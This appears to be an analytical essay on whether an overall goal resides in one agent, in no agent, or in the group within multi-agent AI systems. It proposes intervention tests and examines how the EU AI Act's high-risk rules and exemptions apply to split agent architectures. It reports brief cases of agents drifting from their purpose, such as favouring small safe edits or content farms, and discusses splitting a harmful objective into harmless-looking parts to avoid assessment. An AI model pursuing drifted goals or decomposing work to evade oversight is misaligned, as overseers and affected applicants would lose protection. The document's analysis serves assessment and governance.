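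The philosophers Daniel Dennett and William Lycan offer a stronger argument that no part needs to hold the goal. In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett describes how AI researchers explain a clever capacity, such as playing chess, as the work of a committee of sub-agents, each with a narrower job and less intelligence than the whole. They then divide each sub-agent into a committee of simpler ones, and continue until the members do nothing harder than answer yes or no, which a machine can do. Lycan develops the same idea in *Consciousness* (1987), comparing a person to an institution whose departments have smaller departments of their own.

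By this account, a good decomposition produces simple parts. If one sub-agent still had to understand chess, the researcher would only have moved the problem to that sub-agent. An assessor who finds forty simple briefs therefore learns that somebody split the job well, but learns almost nothing about how demanding the job was. The Hanoi system of Meyerson and colleagues comes close to Dennett's ideal, since every agent follows a short rule and could do so without knowing the puzzle's goal.

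Critics have long objected that explaining intelligence by smaller intelligent agents leads to an endless regress. Dennett answers that the regress ends because each layer needs less intelligence than the one above. That works for the Hanoi system but fails for the clinic. The clinic's designers simplified forty agents, but the orchestrator still has to understand nearly the whole job, so it needs as much intelligence as the whole system.

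Defenders of the no-holder view could answer that the orchestrator is a neural network made of simple arithmetic operations, none of which represents blind patients. Lycan thinks nature has many levels, none of which is the real level of function. But the same argument would show that Abel doesn't hold the goal of having his house painted, because none of his brain cells does. The assessor's question concerns agents that can be briefed, replaced and tested, so the analysis should stop at that level.

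### The group holds the goal

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can itself be an agent, with attitudes that are not a simple function of its members' attitudes. They count something as an agent if it represents its surroundings, has some kind of motivation, and acts on both. By this standard, a small robot that rolls around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright is an agent.

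The argument starts from a voting problem. Suppose three reviewers judge the clinic's finished website and agree that it is ready to publish if and only if both the registration form and the calendar are usable.

| | Is the form usable? | Is the calendar usable? | Is the website ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
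| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer's verdicts are consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict one another. If the group votes on the form and the calendar and derives readiness from those votes, it concludes that the website is ready, although two of its three members think it isn't. The members' views on readiness therefore don't determine the group's view.

If three reviewers each independently approve each part with probability 0.8, this problem arises in about 9.8% of cases. It occurs when one reviewer approves both parts (probability 0.64), one approves only the form (0.16) and one approves only the calendar (0.16). The reviewers can fill these roles in six ways, so the probability is 6 × 0.64 × 0.16 × 0.16.

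List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule avoids the problem entirely. No rule can simultaneously accept every consistent combination of members' views, always give complete and consistent results, count members equally, and settle each question only by the votes on that question, in the same way for all questions. A group that derives its conclusion from the votes on the two parts gives up the last condition, so its view of readiness depends on members' views of other questions.

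Most layered AI systems don't vote. If the orchestrator reads the three reviews and decides for itself, the theorem doesn't apply, because the members no longer count equally. The group's verdict is then the orchestrator's, so the argument for a separate group attitude no longer holds, which leaves the single-holder view. The Hanoi agents do vote, but each vote is for a complete answer, the move together with the new position, so the votes can't combine parts of different answers into a contradiction.

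The same argument applies when software combines the reports. Suppose brief 37 lists a fault only if at least two reviewers found it, and the website goes live automatically when the list is empty. With the verdicts in the table, the list is empty and the website goes live, even though two of the three reviewers thought it wasn't ready and no agent decided to publish it. An assessor who interviewed each agent about readiness would predict the wrong outcome. This is still a verdict about one website, not an overall goal. The aim of publishing only a usable site came from whoever wrote the rule.

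Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, rejects List and Pettit's conclusion, arguing that it depends on the unstated premise that a group's intention need not follow from its members' attitudes by a rule. In the example, the group's intention clearly does follow by a rule, and anyone who knew the rule and all the reviewers' answers could work out the result. List and Pettit can reply that the members' answers to the question itself are still not enough to work it out. That reply is sufficient for an assessor, because scores for each member leave out the rule whether or not the group is an agent in its own right.

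Another objection is that the members are too loosely connected. Blomberg discusses John Haugeland's proposal that two things are separate components if they interact only through a narrow, well-defined channel. The telephone line that carried bearings to the recorder was such a channel, and so is the brief that an orchestrator sends to a worker. By this standard, neither the navigation team nor the clinic's system is a single thing that could hold a goal. The philosopher Andy Clark rejects this standard and asks whether the parts have adapted to rely on one another. The clinic's workers each exist for only one task, so they do poorly on Clark's test too. Long-running systems whose agents share files and notes might do better.

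Critics also say that the information in such a system belongs to individuals. As Blomberg describes the objection, the plotter knows the ship's position, and the chart is only an aid. Blomberg tentatively suggests that a group might still count as an agent if its processing uses representations that no member understands as such. The automatic fault list may be a small example, since an empty list counted as "ready" only in the software.

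Large human institutions are probably the best evidence that a group itself can hold the overall goal. Shapiro describes how an office, such as the US presidency, outlasts each person who occupies it. A president's orders stay in force under later presidents until someone repeals them. Officials can also have authority under a plan without intending anything in particular, as when a bank manager's "Approved" stamp counts as approval whatever the manager was thinking. Masons laid the first foundations of the cathedral of Saint John the Divine in New York at the end of the nineteenth century, and Shapiro writes of masons still laying bricks there. None of the original masons could have been among them, yet the cathedral was still the goal. But one could equally say that each generation of architects held the goal and passed it on in drawings.

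### Three tests

Shapiro inferred what Baker intended by imagining that Charlie left and asking what Baker would do. Similar interventions could help locate the goal in an AI system. No published experiment appears to have run the three tests below. The predictions assume the rest of the system works as usual.

| Test | If one agent holds the goal | If nobody holds it | If the group holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
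| Replace the orchestrator midway and pass on the task tree but not the objective | Planned work continues, but unforeseen choices go wrong until somebody supplies the objective | Planned work continues, and unforeseen choices were already going wrong before the swap | Unforeseen choices still go right, because other agents and shared records restore the goal |
| Give a worker a brief that conflicts with the overall purpose | The worker complies, and the holder reverses the damage on noticing it | The worker complies, and the damage remains unless a routine check covers it | The system catches the conflict, by another route if one is blocked |
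| Introduce a gradual drift that no single agent can see | The drift continues until its effects reach the holder | The drift continues unless some fixed rule happens to oppose it | The system corrects the drift, and also corrects new kinds of drift |

Suppose that after brief 21, the clinic replaces its orchestrator with a different model that has no memory of the project. The calendar's supplier then withdraws it, and the new orchestrator has to choose between a cheap calendar that needs a mouse and a more expensive one that works with a keyboard. The replacement should be a different model because a second copy of the first would probably make the same choice out of habit, whoever held the goal.

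However, the newcomer might work out the objective from the tree, since one title in it, "Book, change and cancel with 2 screen readers", reveals the purpose. A control run could replace the titles with numbers. If the newcomer chooses correctly only when the titles are present, a supporter of the group view will say that the tree was part of the group's memory, and an opponent will say that the newcomer read it and became the new holder of the goal. The test can't show which of them is right. Either way, the assessor learns that the tree contains enough to recover the goal, and so has a good reason to read it.

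Ruan and colleagues ran a loosely similar test in which they replaced a strong orchestrator with a much smaller one, but they made the change before the run and gave both orchestrators the full question.

To test whether a worker holds the overall goal, the researcher can change a brief to conflict with that goal before it reaches the worker, without the orchestrator knowing. For example, brief 14 might tell the worker to delete the nine labels to make the page shorter. Some workers would refuse because they learned in training that labels help blind people, which wouldn't be evidence about this system's goal. The researcher should therefore send the same brief in a project with a different purpose, such as moving the site to a new server, and compare how often workers object.

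If the worker complies, it matters who notices the damage. The clinic's briefs 31 to 36 test the website with screen readers, so those checks should catch missing labels even if nobody holds the goal. A second altered brief should therefore do damage that no planned check covers, such as making the text smaller. The manager would object to this, but an orchestrator that took "blind" to mean "using a screen reader" might let it through, because its goal is narrower than the manager's. The test can show which version of the goal an agent holds as well as whether it holds one.

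Oota and colleagues' household workers received the original task along with their plan, and they often worked around the plan. Because every worker held the overall goal, this result is weak evidence about workers that receive only a brief.

**Agents can cause drift that none of them can see.** Suppose thirty workers each add a helpful label or description to the registration page, and a screen reader takes five seconds to read each one aloud. Each addition is reasonable, but together they make the page take two and a half minutes longer to listen to. The next tester runs out of time and reports where it stopped. The orchestrator has the text at that point shortened, and another tester gets a little further. After several rounds the page is quick enough, although no agent ever knew the total listening time.

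*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a ship that lost an important navigational instrument to an engineering breakdown while entering a harbour. After a rather chaotic search, the team settled into a new division of labour that looked as though somebody had designed it. Parts of the solution came from conscious thought, but the division of mental work arose as people adapted to what seemed to be their own local tasks. Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did.

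The ship incident is the best evidence here for correction without an overseer, but it is a single case, and everyone on the team already wanted to get into the harbour safely. They lacked a view of the new arrangement. The clinic's orchestrator also knew its goal, that patients had to finish booking within fifteen minutes, and lacked only the diagnosis. A thermostat corrects drift that no person has noticed, but its goal comes from the owner, who chose the temperature. To support the view that the group itself holds the goal, a system would have to correct many different kinds of drift, including some that no agent or designer had a rule for.

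Known cases in AI systems suggest that people hold the overall goal. The agents in Cursor's early browser system drifted towards small, safe edits, and the system didn't recover until its developers redesigned it. Anthropic's research agents kept choosing content farms until human testers noticed and the developers changed the prompts. These cases are a biased sample, though, because developers write up the drift they had to fix themselves and have nothing to report when a system quietly corrects its own.

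## Do laws and audit rules examine the parts or the whole?

If people usually know a system's overall goal, a regulator can ask them what it is. The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems by risk, largely works this way. It classifies a system by what its maker intends it to do, so an assessor starts with the system's purpose instead of its agents' individual tasks. But the Act also exempts some systems that perform only narrow tasks. A developer who applied those exemptions to one agent at a time could exempt most of a system whose overall purpose is high-risk.

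### What counts as a system, and what it is for

Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and works out from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, "for explicit or implicit objectives". The definition doesn't specify a number of agents, so it leaves open where one system ends and another begins. The clinic's orchestrator and its forty workers together fit the definition, and the worker with brief 14 probably fits it alone.

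Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider (the company that develops it or puts it on the market) intends, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this definition to general-purpose products. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them.

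The provider of an orchestrator that accepts any request has to classify the system before selling it, when no customer has given it an objective and it hasn't written any briefs. The classification therefore depends on the provider's description of the system. A customer who later turns the product into a recruitment tool may take on the provider's legal duties under Article 25, which covers anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

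Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI systems that are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts, or are regulated products themselves, if the product needs an independent safety assessment. Article 6(2) covers specific uses that Annex III lists in eight areas, including education, law enforcement and employment. The employment uses include recruiting or selecting people.

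Whether a system is classified as high-risk isn't evidence of how complex its goal is. Repairing the clinic's website probably falls outside Annex III, however many briefs it takes, while a program that only ranks twenty job applicants by suitability falls within it.

### Exemptions for narrow tasks

Article 6(3) can exempt a system with an Annex III use from the high-risk rules if the system meets any one of four conditions. The examples below are from the European Commission's draft or the Act's introductory text.

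| Condition | An example that qualifies | An example that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the year group applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful", or scoring them |
| Improving work that a person has finished | Polishing a text that somebody has already drafted | Replacing a person's plan with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them | Flagging oddities in a teacher's grading | Working out criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
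| Preparing for an assessment | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending what to decide in a particular case |

All four conditions exist because such a system typically doesn't materially influence the decision. The Commission wants providers to interpret the conditions narrowly, but the provider judges whether its own system meets one. The provider must write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can check the classification later and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

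No exemption applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The Commission describes a tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions. The tool could qualify as pattern detection, but it loses the exemption because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. Grouping people by age or height doesn't necessarily count as profiling.

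The Act therefore applies its high-risk rules to a system based on its purpose, but bases exemptions mostly on the system's tasks. An assessor of the clinic's briefs could make the mistake of reading the tasks without considering the purpose.

### Recruitment split among four agents

In an invented example, a supermarket chain receives 600 applications for a store manager job and gives an orchestrator the objective "find the best 20 people to interview". The orchestrator divides the work among four agents. A regional manager reads the resulting list and decides whom to invite. The table classifies each agent as if its provider sold it separately for use in recruitment.

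| Agent | Its task | Classification alone |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Copy each applicant's jobs, dates and qualifications into a table | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Duplicate remover | Remove repeated applications | Probably exempt, if it removes only exact copies |
| Summariser | Describe each applicant in 100 words | Depends on what it writes |
| Ranker | Put the applicants in order of suitability | High-risk |
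| All four together | Find the best 20 | High-risk |

The parser is an easy case, because the Act's introductory text lists turning unstructured data into structured data as a narrow procedural task. The text also lists detecting duplicates, but in its example about visa files, the Commission permits software that marks exact duplicates only if it doesn't hide or filter out documents. An agent that deleted near-copies could throw away an applicant's corrected CV, and might not qualify.

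The summariser is harder to classify. A summary that only repeats facts from the application could count as preparatory work, but such work must have very little potential effect on the assessment that follows. A summary that leaves out a qualification could move an applicant from 15th place to 60th. If the summariser also wrote "would struggle to manage a large team", it would be evaluating the applicant's likely performance at work. That is profiling, so the agent would be high-risk on its own.

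The ranker doesn't qualify for any of the exemptions. Ranking people is a value judgement rather than a procedural step, it produces an evaluation of each case rather than general background, and it involves profiling the applicants. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), an article on a legal directory's website, gives automated candidate ranking as a typical high-risk use. The regional manager's final say doesn't change this, because the Commission treats human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems, not a way to avoid that classification.

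Under the Commission's draft, the parser and the duplicate remover lose their exemptions because they feed a ranking that influences decisions about individual people. If the chain removed the ranker and its managers read all 600 applications themselves, both tools could keep their exemptions.

An assessor who classified the agents separately and took the strictest result would have been right about this system, because one agent does the ranking, but would go wrong if no agent did. Suppose one agent extracts each applicant's years of experience, another counts their qualifications, and an ordinary spreadsheet adds the two numbers and sorts the list. Each agent's task resembles the parser's, and the spreadsheet probably isn't an AI system at all. The applicants are still ranked by apparent suitability, but an assessor who examined each part separately would find no high-risk component.

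### Is the assembly one system?

In its draft, the Commission treats several AI systems as a single system when they form part of a larger one and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It writes that "split architectures are assessed as a whole", to stop providers from designing systems to avoid the rules. The same applies to agents that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Functions that are genuinely separable from the high-risk system and don't contribute to outputs that materially influence an individual case can remain exempt.

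The answer is yes if the draft's interpretation holds. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that it hadn't adopted a final version as of 20 November. Adoption wouldn't settle the matter, because the guidelines aren't binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

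The draft is also unclear about how far the rule extends. Under paragraph 75, on combined systems, an agent's membership of an agentic system matters only if the agents jointly serve a high-risk purpose. A later passage removes the exemption from a system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that condition. It cites paragraph 72, which is about a different subject, probably by mistake for paragraph 75. If so, the condition more likely applies there too. If the condition does not apply, a parser could lose its exemption merely by working alongside other agents.

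It is also unclear who is responsible for the whole system. The supermarket chain might buy the parser from one company and the ranker from another, then connect them itself. The passage on combined systems doesn't identify the provider of such an assembly. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which divides responsibility among the companies in a supply chain. Until those guidelines appear, the parser's supplier and the supermarket chain could both reasonably believe that the parser is exempt.

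### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. For high-risk systems, it mainly delayed when duties begin. The start date for Annex III uses, including recruitment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm briefing from December, gives the same dates.

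The Omnibus appears to have changed the exemptions much less. Legal 500's account of the main amendments mentions no change to the Article 6(3) conditions. It describes the exemption for narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, the exclusion of profiling, and the provider's duties to document its reasoning and register the system as the current rules. The route through regulated products did change for machinery. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the EU moved its machinery law to a different section of Annex I so that sector-specific rules would govern AI in machines, because applying the machinery law and the AI Act together might have created overlaps.

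Two other changes affect systems built from several companies' agents. Article 25 now requires written agreements with suppliers of AI models, tools and components, and sets out the information, technical access and help that an original provider owes to a company that takes over its role. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The agreements could give the supermarket chain some of the information it needs to assess the parser and the ranker together, but they don't require anyone to test the combination.

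The transitional rule is harder to apply to agents. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, though public authorities' systems have to comply by August 2030 in any case. Replacing the ranker would presumably count as a significant change. But an orchestrator can divide the same objective differently from one day to the next without any change to its code, and it isn't obvious whether "design" covers only the software or also the splits it produces.

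Companies also have few standards to follow. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. The EU therefore has no finished standard for testing the performance of a high-risk system, with one agent or many.

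### Testing the agents together

The Commission assesses the whole system partly to prevent evasion, but there is also a case for doing so when no one is trying to evade the rules. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, written for the Australian government in August 2026, the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute argues that failures "do not decompose across individual agents", so organisations have to govern the system of interacting agents as well as each agent in it. Some failures happen only when agents interact, and one agent's mistake can spread or grow as others act on it.

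Suppose the parser in the supermarket's system leaves "years of experience" blank when an applicant's dates are unclear. This is a sensible choice, and its tests reward it for not guessing. The ranker also passes its tests, which use complete records. But the ranker reads a blank as zero, so applicants with unclear dates fall to the bottom of the list. Both agents have followed their instructions, and no test of either one alone would reveal the problem. Running several copies of the parser wouldn't help because, as the institute points out, copies made from one specification repeat the same flaw.

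Gradient Institute describes evaluation as checking that both the system and its agents are fit for purpose, before deployment and throughout their use. Who can do this depends on who controls the agents. If one organisation runs all of them, it can test the whole system. If several organisations connect their agents under shared rules, each can fully examine only its own agents and needs the others' cooperation to examine the rest. On the open internet, there may be nobody who can require a joint test. A chain that bought its parser and ranker but runs both itself is closest to the first case, though it may know little about how either was built.

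Testing the whole also requires a definition of success, and the legal documents may not give a complete one. The provider's documentation might say that the supermarket's system "ranks applicants for management jobs". That description wouldn't show that the orchestrator had taken "best" to mean "most years in retail". A tester who relied on it could confirm that the system produced a ranking without checking whether it was the ranking the company wanted.

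The institute's paper is a framework based on existing research and conversations with industry, not an experiment. The companies it consulted in mid-2026 rarely built systems of deliberately coordinated agents, except for coding. In customer-facing systems, usually only one agent worked at a time, and each handoff passed on the whole original context, which left little room for misunderstanding. Failures between agents may therefore be uncommon in many current products, but should become more likely if companies connect more agents.

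The paper's evidence is also about safety, so it doesn't show that separate scores understate the complexity of a system's goal. Zheng and colleagues' rule at ExxonMobil, that assessors should rate the composed system, is more relevant to that question because it concerns what the system can do. The system's purpose is a separate reason to examine the whole, because a harmful objective can be divided into parts that each look harmless.
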